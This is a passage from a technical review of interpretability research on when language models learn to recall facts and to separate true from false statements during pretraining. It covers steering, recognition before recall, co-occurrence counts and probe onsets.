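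Truth is not one of the four traits. The closest is sycophancy, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues define as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true, but this describes a speaker's behavior rather than the truth of a statement. Their method doesn't work on the first two checkpoints (4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens) because the model can't yet write usable text. A truth vector comes from labelled sentences that the model only has to read, so an experimenter could extract one from any checkpoint.

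### Is the early model simply too weak?

An early checkpoint may fail to benefit from steering because it is bad at the task, even if it already has a good truth direction, but ARC Challenge scores are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. With 25 worked examples in the prompt, She and colleagues' fine-tuned checkpoint at 7% of training scored 40.5%, and the final one scored 49.4%. Guessing gives about 25%, so the 7% checkpoint already had nearly two-thirds of the final checkpoint's margin over guessing. The checkpoint at 95% of training scored 49.9%, yet steering helped only at the final checkpoint. Either something other than ability at the task changed, or the late benefit is partly noise.

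The strength of the push is a more likely cause of the early losses. She and colleagues report using a factor of 40 throughout, although their limitations section gives about 10 as the best value for this family of models. Activation length changes a lot during pretraining, so a fixed factor can be mild at one checkpoint and too strong at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this by setting each push to a fixed fraction of the average activation length. Even so, in Apertus-8B, their second model, a push of half that length along the evil direction made the text incoherent at checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, and they had to reduce the push to a fifth of the average length.

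Steering towards truth, unlike steering towards anger, also depends on whether the model has learned the answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, using one direction common to several kinds of truthfulness and others specific to a single kind. Most of the specific directions improved the answers, mainly by raising the model's confidence in answers it already had right and rarely by correcting wrong ones. The common direction made the answers worse. So even a fully trained model can have a general truth direction that separates true from false statements well but is bad for steering.

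If steering mostly brings out facts a model has stored, its benefit should grow with recall even when the truth direction stays the same. In Pythia-6.9B, recall was close to zero at step 1,000, so steering could have improved almost no answers then, regardless of the truth direction.

A fairer test would steer each checkpoint only on facts it can already recall, scale the steering vector to the length of the activations, and use a random vector as a control. It would also swap vectors between checkpoints. If the final model's vector worked in an early checkpoint but the checkpoint's own vector didn't, the problem would be the early vector. If neither worked, the early model might be too weak, or the direction might have rotated so far during training that the final vector doesn't fit the early model.

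## Recalling a fact and recognising it as true: which comes first

Steering towards truth mostly brings out facts that a model has already stored, so it matters whether a model learns to recall a fact before or after it can tell true statements about it from false ones. In the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, recall came first and the truth signal appeared about 6,500 steps later. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports the opposite order, with models able to judge whether an answer was right before they could produce it. Both results are probably correct, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of model.

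### Recognition first in fine-tuned models

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. There are 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), and a language model wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. The researchers fine-tuned eight finished chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. Each epoch, or pass through the data, includes every fact ten times.

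After every epoch, they tested the models with questions that never appeared in training. To test recall, they asked questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" To test recognition, they gave the model the same question with a proposed answer. They asked once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, because chat models tend to agree with whatever the user proposes.

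Recognition rose before recall in all four families and at both sizes. For a while, a model could score well above chance on recognition while its recall was near zero. The gap closed sooner in the larger models and never closed in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini. The training loss did not reveal the gap, since it could fall smoothly while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

Recognition also lasted longer than recall. Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, starting 0, 3, 6 or 12 epochs after the models had acquired the invented ones. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models and in those that had spent more epochs on the invented facts.

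A third experiment replaced the answer in every paraphrase of a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then recalled the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as true.

This result is the most informative about how the models judge whether a statement is true. If they recalled the answer and compared it with the proposed one, they would have rejected the old answer as soon as recall switched to the new one. Their judgment more likely depends on how strongly they associate the two names. The new sentences strengthen one association without stating that the other is wrong, so both can remain strong.

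The one-layer model from the theory would behave similarly. Suppose an update changes only which answer the subject pushes towards. The old answer still adds its subject's entry, so the old pair keeps the 2α₁α₂ part of the cancellation that marked it as true. If all four coefficients are equal, this part is half of the original truth signal.

### Balanced accuracy and plausible wrong answers

A model that accepts every claim gets all the true ones right, so accuracy on true claims alone says little. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims the model accepts, A, and the share of false claims it rejects, R. Saying yes to everything scores 50%. If a fraction α of the claims are false, the general formula is

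accuracy = (1 − α)·A + α·R

and the best constant answer scores the larger of α and 1 − α. When only a tenth of the claims are false, a model has to beat 90% to show that it recognises anything.

A model that knows nothing can score about 50% on recognition by guessing, but its recall will be close to zero because it will almost never guess the name of an invented drug. Raw scores for the two abilities therefore differ by about 50 points before any learning. Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts. The smallest, GPT 5.4 nano, had a recall of 0.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.39, the largest raw gap of the three GPT 5.4 sizes. But guessing would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, so this gap isn't evidence of recognition.

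The choice of false statements matters as much as the scoring. Any model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" from the type of word alone, but rejecting "The capital of France is London" takes knowledge of France. Davidson and colleagues make this point, but their own false claims about the invented facts are fairly easy to reject. For example, they propose Hoibalbali as a cure for a real disease such as malaria, which a model can reject using what it has learned about malaria treatments. It may accept the true claim only because both names appeared in the training sentences.

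The researchers' test questions leave out false claims that pair Hoibalbali with another of the invented diseases, because an imaginary drug has no well-defined effect on an imaginary disease. But those pairs are the ones that would show whether the model had learned which drug goes with which disease. Without them, recognition could appear to come before recall partly because the model is familiar with the names.

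The test on real facts uses wrong answers that are harder to reject. For basketball games, Davidson and colleagues changed the true final score by 1 to 10 points. On games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the exact score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. But partial knowledge helps here too. A model that remembers only who won can reject a false score that reverses the result, but it needs both numbers to pass the recall test.

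One contrary result may also depend on the wrong answers used. Song and colleagues, cited by Davidson and colleagues, found no gap between recall and recognition when they tested a Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had seen these facts often enough for recall to catch up. But Song and colleagues had the model judge its own sampled answers, which may have made recognition harder, because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it is most likely to accept as true.

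### The plateau before recall

Davidson and colleagues started from finished models, which already had the machinery for recalling facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how that machinery forms in new models, mostly with 44 million parameters. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, each giving six attributes in random order: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The wording for each attribute came from a set of 20 templates. The researchers tested the models on each person using five other templates, so a model couldn't pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

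The loss was measured on the attributes alone. A model that has learned which values are possible, but nothing about any particular person, has a loss equal to the entropy of the values. With lists of 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 subjects and 500 companies, plus the possible birth dates, this entropy is about 9.8 bits per attribute. A lower loss means the model has stored something about individuals.

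The loss fell quickly to the no-knowledge level, stayed there for a long time with recall near zero, and then dropped as the model began to connect names with attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. One statistical explanation is that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person, and each person comes up less often in a larger population.

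Zucchet and colleagues found that the model keeps changing during the plateau, even though its scores stay flat. To predict an employer, the last layers have to use the tokens of the person's name. Early in training, the model attends mostly to words such as "works for", which indicate the type of attribute but not the person. Attention to the name grows during the plateau. While this attention is weak, the error signal from a wrong prediction barely reaches the name tokens, so the model learns little about the person.

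To test this, they saved a model at several points in training and then trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those of the saved one. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the saved model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with those from an untrained model, as one would expect if early attention favours the wrong words.

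Training on fewer people also shortens the plateau. So does making some people appear much more often than others, because the model can build its attention patterns on the common ones. A mixture that is too uneven backfires, probably because the model overfits to the common people. Even in a less uneven mixture, the model takes longer to learn the rare people. Zucchet and colleagues got more facts into the model by training first on a subset of people and then on everyone.

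During the plateau, when the loss stays at the no-knowledge level, the model's predictions contain almost no information about which city belongs to which person, so they can't favour the right city over a wrong one. A new model can therefore recognise facts before recalling them only between the end of the plateau and the point where the right answer becomes its top prediction. Zucchet and colleagues didn't test recognition, so their results don't show how long this interval lasts.

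They did find that once a model has learned facts about some people, it makes confident wrong predictions about people it has not trained on. When it then trains on new people, it has to correct those predictions first, which would delay recall in models like those of Davidson and colleagues. Meanwhile, it rapidly loses facts it had stored. The attention patterns hardly change during this time, so the facts are probably lost through changes to the feedforward blocks, where they are stored.

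### A stored fact that the prompt doesn't retrieve

Recall also depends on how the experimenter asks. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 invented capitals. One copy saw each capital only as a statement ("The capital of A is B."), while the other saw it in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a command. Both copies then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table gives the share of the new capitals that each copy produced exactly.

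| Prompt | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

The two copies stored the new facts equally well, judging by the first row. The copy that had seen only statements couldn't produce the new facts after a list entry, and training it on them for four times as long left that score at zero. The skill of answering in a given form carried over from one set of facts to another. Earlier practice on currencies, or even on capitals matched with the wrong countries, made the new capitals much easier to retrieve.

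Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the activation at the last token before the answer. When they replaced this activation in the list prompt with the one from the statement prompt, accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 0.997 to 0.023. An activation from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so it can't have contained the answer. Instead, it supplied a state in which the later layers could look up the answer.

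The point in training when a model can recall a fact depends on the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues tested recall in the format their models had trained on, which is the easiest case. Davidson and colleagues trained on statements and tested with questions, so some of the delay they found could be in retrieval rather than storage. Retrieval probably doesn't explain most of the delay, because chat models have had a lot of practice with questions. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, a more capable model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already answered 60% of the list prompts after training on statements alone.

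The recognition question also has an advantage over any recall prompt because it names both the drug and the disease. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer questions that require "B is A". A paraphrase that puts the drug before the disease may therefore do little to help the model name the drug when given the disease, but it could still help the model judge the pair when it sees both.

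### One competitor or a thousand

Even with the same prompt and the same stored association, a true/false choice is easier than recall because there are fewer possible answers. Suppose a model gives every candidate answer a score. The scores of wrong answers vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The score of the right answer has the same standard deviation but a higher average, d, which grows as the fact appears more often in the training data.

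The table shows three ways of using these scores. An experimenter can compare the right answer's score with that of one wrong answer, which gives the AUROC. On a test where half the claims are true, a model can judge a single claim by checking whether the claim's score is above d/2. To recall the fact, the model has to score the right answer above all the wrong answers, here 1,000 of them.

| Lead d | Beats one wrong answer (AUROC) | Correct verdict on one claim | Beats 1,000 wrong answers |
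|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% | 41% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

At a lead of 2 standard deviations, the right answer outscores a random wrong one 92% of the time but outscores all 1,000 wrong answers only 12% of the time. The highest of 1,000 random scores is usually a little above 3, so a few wrong answers will usually be ahead by chance. Recognition therefore comes before recall, even though both depend on one steadily growing association. The model doesn't need to learn recognition as a separate skill.

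This also explains why some models accepted two answers after an update. If the old answer still has a lead of 3 and the new one has reached 5, the model usually recalls the new answer, but it accepts both because both leads are well above any reasonable cut-off for judging an answer true.

The choice of thresholds can reverse the order. Recall passes 10% when the lead is just under 2, but AUROC doesn't pass 0.95 until the lead is about 2.3, so an experimenter using these thresholds would report that recall came first. With thresholds of 0.75 for AUROC and 50% for recall, recognition would come first by a wide margin. Recall also needs a smaller lead when there are fewer plausible answers. With ten competitors instead of 1,000, the right answer wins 66% of the time at a lead of 2. CounterFact has few common answers, which may be one reason why recall rose so early in Pythia, alongside the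 probe's performance.

Finished models also recognise answers that they can't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, which is close to an AUROC for each question. They used three kinds of score: the probability that the model writes the answer, the probability of the word "True" when the model judges the answer, and the output of a linear probe on the activations.

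In all three models the probe ranked the answers better than either score based on the model's output, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The wrong answers were the model's own guesses, which makes them hard to rank below the right one. Gekhman and colleagues tested finished chat models and trained their probe on labelled questions, so the result doesn't show when either ability develops during pretraining. It does show that a model's stated judgement of a fact can differ from a probe's, and that the probe can be more sensitive.

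### Why the small models show the opposite order

If recognition is easier than recall, the late truth signal in the small models needs an explanation. Recognition can't come after recall if it is measured by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a right and a wrong answer. If the right answer is a single token and the model ranks it first, it is more probable than any wrong answer. In the models of Ravfogel and colleagues, this test would therefore have separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly as soon as the models could recall the facts, long before the probe did.

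An experimenter can test recall by comparing two probabilities outside the network, but a truth probe works only if the network has made the comparison itself. A network can predict "Paris" after "France" without later checking whether "Paris" appeared. The small models developed this check from scratch during the delay between recall and recognition, and their mostly true training data gave little reward for it.

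The chat models of Davidson and colleagues had no such delay. They had been trained on trillions of tokens and trained to answer questions about whether something is correct, so they could already check claims. To judge whether a new fact was true, they needed to learn only a weak association.

This suggests that both orders could occur in a single pretraining run. The model would first store some facts, then develop a check that works on them, and a truth probe would begin to succeed. Because the check would already exist, the model could come to recognise later facts as true before it could recall them. Jang and colleagues make this more plausible by showing a model that learns a general operation on one set of facts and applies it to another. Their operation is retrieval rather than checking, so this supports the idea only by analogy.

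Davidson and colleagues note that a direct test at the scale of pretraining has yet to be done, but their method could be used for a smaller one. An experimenter could continue training an early and a late Pythia checkpoint on ordinary text mixed with invented facts. For each fact, they would track whether the model completes the sentence correctly, whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, and whether a truth probe fitted on other facts classifies it as true. The wrong answers should come from other invented subjects, so that the model can't pick the right answer just because the name is familiar. If the explanation is right, the early checkpoint should recall the new facts well before the probe can classify them correctly, while at the late checkpoint the probe should succeed before the model can recall them.

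## How often a fact appears in the training data

A right answer's lead over wrong ones presumably grows with exposure, and at any checkpoint the model has seen some facts far more often than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in OLMo-2's pretraining text and found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. An onset for a whole test set therefore averages over facts with very different amounts of exposure. If exposure is what matters, the number of training steps is only a rough substitute for how often the model has seen each fact.

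The two clocks are hard to tell apart for any single fact. Developers shuffle the text, so a fact that appears r times per billion tokens has appeared about n = rt times after t billion tokens, and

log n = log r + log t

An experimenter has to compare facts that appear at different rates to separate the effect of exposure from that of training time. If only exposure matters, doubling the rate r should have the same effect as doubling the training time t. If the model first needs some general ability, such as attending to the name in the sentence, common and rare facts will become learnable at the same step, even though the model will have seen the common ones many more times.

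### Counting a fact up to a checkpoint

A fact can be worded in many ways, so researchers usually count co-occurrences, which are stretches of text that contain both the fact's subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". The stretch may be a document, a training sequence or a sentence, and the choice changes the total. What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), a search index for open corpora, counts documents across a whole corpus, so it gives one total per fact, as of the end of training.

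For an earlier checkpoint, the count should include only the data the model had trained on by then. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this called Batch Search. It goes through the batches in training order, records every position at which one of about 10,000 names appears, and counts a co-occurrence whenever two names fall in the same sequence. Adding up the counts from the batches before step t gives the total at step t. Searching the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's data took 900 processors about a day. The counts at the end of training agree closely with WIMBD's, which are about 6% higher because a long document can contain two names that never share a sequence.

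The method needs the checkpoints, the training text and the order of the batches, so it works only on fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained on a public corpus, but Merullo and colleagues had no accurate record of its batches, so they had to use counts from the whole corpus.

Searching for an entity by name misses some mentions and includes unrelated ones. A search for "Buffalo Bills", an American football team, misses passages that call it "the team", and adding "Buffalo" as an alias brings in the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) linked entity mentions in English Wikipedia to unique identifiers and trained 12 small models on the result, making it possible to look up the entities mentioned in each training step. When they retrieved many passages per entity, the precision of string search fell as low as 27%,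 while their index stayed above 97%. According to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-12B's accuracy on factual questions follows an entity's total frequency more closely than the frequency of the particular name in the question.

Co-occurrence is also a limited guide to truth because it ignores what the text asserts. A page debunking the claim that vaccines cause autism adds one to the count for "vaccines" and "autism" together, just as a page spreading the claim does.

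### When a relation becomes a linear map

Merullo and colleagues used these counts to ask when a relation such as "capital of" becomes linear inside a model. Take a prompt like "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o the activation at the last token after the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated, nonlinear way. The relation is linear to the extent that one matrix W and one vector b give

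o ≈ βWs + b

for nearly every subject, so that the same W takes Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. To find W, the researchers measure how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, and average the results over eight examples. The vector b is the average of what remains. This procedure underestimates the slope, so they multiply W by a constant β, chosen separately for each relation.

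Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same token as the full model. Causality tests whether the model's later layers respond to the structure. The experimenter uses an approximate inverse of W to calculate what change to s would turn "trumpet" into "guitar", makes that change, and checks whether the model now predicts "guitar". Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because an early checkpoint may predict the same token for almost every subject, and a map that always returns that token would score high on faithfulness.

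The study measured 24 relations in the fully trained GPT-J and at eight checkpoints of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion training tokens. Causality correlated at 0.82 with a relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences, and less strongly with how often the subject or object appeared alone. Mean causality exceeded 0.9 above an average co-occurrence count that differed between models.

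| Model | Average co-occurrences needed | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 | sequences, up to each checkpoint |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 | documents, whole corpus |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 | sequences, up to each checkpoint |

The threshold in the OLMo models didn't depend on the point in training. Relations that had passed it by 41 billion tokens already had good linear maps, and others acquired them later. In OLMo-7B, a relation whose pairs average 50,000 co-occurrences over 2 trillion tokens would pass the threshold after about 40 billion tokens, while one whose pairs average 2,000 would need a trillion.

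This is the best evidence that the data seen matters more than the step count, but it has gaps. The first checkpoint comes after 41 billion tokens, long after Pythia's truth probe had begun to improve, so the result can't rule out an earlier period when the model must learn some English before any number of co-occurrences is enough. The thresholds are also averages over a relation. If one pair in a hundred co-occurs 99,010 times and the others ten times each, the average is 1,000, although the model has rarely seen most of the pairs. Common relations also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining again on altered data.

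A linear map isn't necessary for recall, either. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for this relation was only 44%, and its pairs co-occurred just 21 times on average. A fairly good map can also form before recall is accurate. For the relation between foods and countries, causality at one checkpoint was 65% when accuracy was 42%. Fitting W on examples that the model answers wrongly worked as well as fitting it on correct ones.

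The difference between the two OLMo models suggests that larger models need less exposure to a fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in tests of finished models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Parameter count and the topic's frequency in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models. A co-occurrence threshold therefore applies only to one size of model, and probably only to one method of counting.

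### Estimating counts from activations

If frequency affects the activations, it should be possible to estimate frequency from them. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a name appeared in OLMo's training data. Its inputs were the scores of the linear maps and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They tested it on relations it had not been trained on.

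For the object of a fact, such as "The Beatles" for John Lennon, about 70% of the forest's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in the training data. Without the scores of the linear maps, the forest did little better than always guessing the average. A forest fitted on OLMo also worked on GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten, compared with 42% when the forest used only probabilities and accuracy.

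These estimates are much too coarse to date an onset, because the typical error is a factor of eight. Estimates for the same object can also vary widely with the subject. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The forest did worst on subject-object co-occurrences, the quantity that the thresholds use, where it was barely better than guessing the average.

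### Recall from one checkpoint to the next

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured OLMo-7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 steps after that. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved over the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens.

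The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability that the model recalled it was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 (about 20 and 41 billion tokens), had reached 0.95 by step 30,000 (125 billion), and was 0.93 at step 400,000. This pattern would be expected if a general skill limits recall at first and exposure limits it afterwards. The skill might be as narrow as answering in the test's format, "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". Merullo and colleagues, who put five examples in each prompt, found that frequency already mattered at 41 billion tokens.

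Liu and colleagues counted co-occurrences over the whole corpus, not up to each checkpoint. This matters little for common facts. With shuffled data, the count at a checkpoint is roughly the same fraction of the total for each of these facts, so every logarithm shifts by about the same amount and the correlation barely changes. The approximation fails for rare facts. At step 10,000 of 400,000, a fact that appears 40 times by the end has appeared once on average, and many such facts haven't appeared at all.

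Correlations this high describe groups of facts, since the probability of recall has to be an average over several of them. Frequency is a much worse guide to single facts. Liu and colleagues also looked for the count that best divides recalled facts from the rest, and for English it was 108, with an accuracy of 82%. But OLMo recalls most of the English facts. On the 914 that remain after removing those shared with other languages, the rule is right 751 times, and a rule that always predicts "recalled" is right 747 times. For Arabic, where OLMo recalls few facts, the gain over always predicting "not recalled" is a single fact out of 1,197. (They chose the cut-off to maximise accuracy, so another one might separate the two groups better.)

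In languages other than English, the model recalled many facts that the classifier predicted it would miss. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer from English, because the activations for these facts are closer to those for their English versions than is the case for rare facts the model gets wrong. If so, counting a fact's appearances in one language understates the model's exposure to it. But these successes were also concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where guessing is easiest.

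The early plateau in English is partly due to the choice of facts. More than a third of them are about the capital or continent of a country, and the model will have processed these facts many times within the first 200 billion tokens. Wu and Wei's statements include more obscure subjects, which may be why their probe kept improving for far longer.

The small Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues are further evidence that the content of the text matters more than its amount. The models were trained on at most 21.6 billion tokens, yet on questions whose subject and answer often appear together they scored 66%, about the same as Pythia-1.4B (67%) and OLMo-1B (66%). Over all questions they scored only 7.4%, compared with 8.7% for Pythia and 10.4% for OLMo, mostly because they failed on rare facts. Over the course of training, the models learned frequent facts more than rare ones, but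 also forgot them more.

### Equal counts, unequal learning

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and saved 42 checkpoints. They counted the sentences that contained both the subject and object of each fact, and at each checkpoint they grouped the facts by how often they had appeared so far. Among facts with the same count, accuracy rose early in training and then changed little, whereas it would have been the same at every checkpoint if only the count mattered. So the pace of learning facts seems to depend mainly on the model's general ability at first and on exposure later.

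Their finished models also differed at the same counts. On facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, accuracy ranged from 26% to 33%, and larger models of the same design did better. On more common facts all eight scored between 79% and 89%, with no consistent advantage for size. To compare the models, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of recalling a fact that has appeared x times:

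F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α is 0.084 for a GPT-2 model with 209 million parameters and 0.103 for a LLaMA model with 208 million. By this formula, GPT-2 needs about 290 sentences to match what LLaMA achieves with 100. The formula is unreliable for common facts. It gives GPT-2 an accuracy of 51% at 1,000 sentences and 59% at 10,000, but the measured accuracy for facts that appear in more than 1,024 sentences is 83%.

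The variety of contexts a fact appears in matters, as well as how often it appears. In *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), each of 100 artificial facts appeared equally often but in a varying share of ten templates, which set the surrounding tokens, the positions of the fact, or both. When a fact appeared in only one or two templates, a small transformer recalled it perfectly in those but, unless the fact always occupied the same positions, often failed in the others, however long it trained. With nine templates, recall generalised but took longer to develop. After 3,000 steps, recall in unfamiliar templates was best when facts had appeared in an intermediate number of templates, but by step 16,000 the most varied data had caught up.

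All these runs had the same number of exposures but quite different onsets. Larger models seem to benefit from variety too. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B learned facts best from a mixture of textbook passages, blog posts and questions with answers, with the amount of text held fixed.

Chan and colleagues' experiment on comparing countries by area provides the best direct evidence that changing the data changes the timing, although it did not use a truth probe. They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus a small share of sentences stating which of two countries is larger. The models began to choose the correct country at about step 2,500 when these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, and within the first 1,000 steps when they made up 1%. At 0.01%, the models never did. Before learning the comparison, the models tended to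 choose the country whose name had appeared more often. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison earlier.

### Why the thresholds don't carry over to truth

Linear maps for relations form in OLMo-7B once subjects and objects have co-occurred 1,000 times, but this doesn't show that the model can then tell true statements from false ones. Each relation has its own map W, which gives the correct object for a subject. A truth direction should instead classify whole statements as true or false across different relations, such as capitals and employers.

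Even a perfect map would not make truth readable. To judge "The capital of France is Rome", the network would have to compare the object that the map predicts with the one in the sentence. If u is the vector for the object in the sentence, a natural score is

u · (Ws + b)

which multiplies the object's vector by the subject's. A linear probe can only add a score for the subject to a score for the object, and, as with the one-layer model, no such sum can separate true from false for every pairing. The network has to make the comparison itself, and nothing in the thresholds shows when it learns to do so.

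In the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth probe began to succeed only after each fact had appeared about 3,750 times, over seven times as often as recall required. A higher share of true examples delayed the probe's success, even though every fact still appeared equally often. If the truth co-occurrence hypothesis is right, the relevant count may be how often false statements appear near one another. Separating true from false could also require fewer appearances of a fact than forming a linear map does, since a finished model can recognise a fact after less exposure than it needs to recall it. The sharp drop in OLMo-3 7B's probe error during its short second stage would also be hard to explain by counts alone, unless the text in that stage contained unusually many facts.

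No published study seems to have compared a truth probe's success on each fact with that fact's count in the training data. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed, a limitation such a study would also address. A direction fitted on probable and improbable text was surprisingly effective at changing their models' verdicts, though less so than the truth directions, and it classified true and false statements poorly.

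Pythia would suit the experiment, because the counts at each step would be identical for all its sizes. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs could provide the statements. For each pair, Batch Search would count how often the subject had appeared with the true object (n₁) and with the false one (n₂) up to each checkpoint, including aliases. The experimenter would fit a probe on other relations at the same checkpoint and record whether it scored the true statement above the false one. The probability P of success could then be modelled as

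log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log(1 + n₁) − c log(1 + n₂) + d log t

where t is the number of tokens processed. If exposure explains the timing, d will be near zero. A large d would mean that the probe improves with training even on facts whose counts stay the same, as recall did early on in Christoph and colleagues' models.

The most informative statements would be those whose false version is more familiar than the true one. Sydney probably appears alongside Australia more often than Canberra does, so a probe that tracks association rather than truth will score "The capital of Australia is Sydney" above the correct statement. Common facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, so a second version of the experiment should add invented facts to the training text at randomly assigned rates. Each rate would need the same variety of wordings, since the results of Behnia and colleagues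 suggest that variety can change when a model begins to separate true from false statements, even if each fact appears the same number of times.

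## What else could make a probe succeed early or late

Besides how often a model has seen a fact, the point in training when a probe first succeeds can depend on the wording of the statements, the size of the activations, the choice of score and general changes in the network. Most of the experiments showing this used finished models or tested properties other than truth, so they apply only by analogy to when a model comes to separate true from false statements. They do give an idea of how far off an estimate of that point can be.

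### Words that give the label away

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson probed the re-run of OLMo-2 1B's early training for moral content, at 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes used four sets of sentence pairs. In the first set, one loaded word decides the label ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman"). The second swaps a pleasant adjective for an unpleasant one, and the third breaks a rule of grammar. In the fourth, the sentences differ in one or two mild words whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence. For instance, lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother counts as moral, and lying to humiliate him counts as immoral.

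The probes read the average activation over all the tokens of a sentence. An onset is the point where accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reaches 70%. The table also gives the score of a word-count classifier, which is based only on which words a sentence contains and uses no language model.

| What the pairs differ in | Onset (step) | Probe at onset | Word-count classifier | Probe at step 36,000 |
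|---|---|---|---|---|
| one loaded word | 1,000 | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| one adjective | 2,000 | 79% | 80% | 98% |
| mild words in context | 5,000 | 71% | 63% | 77% |
| grammar | 6,000 | 72% | 59% | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson points out that the onsets come in the same order as the sets' difficulty for the word-count classifier, easiest first. At the first two onsets, the probe does no better than that classifier. At step 1,000 it scores 76% (about 80% at the best layer), while counting words gives 86%. That onset marks when a probe can start to tell loaded words from neutral ones, and the model need not have learned anything about morality by then.

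The order of the last two sets is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson split the mild-word pairs into fitting and test data in four ways, and the onset was at step 4,000 for two of the splits and step 7,000 for the other two. The grammar onset at step 6,000 comes from a single split.

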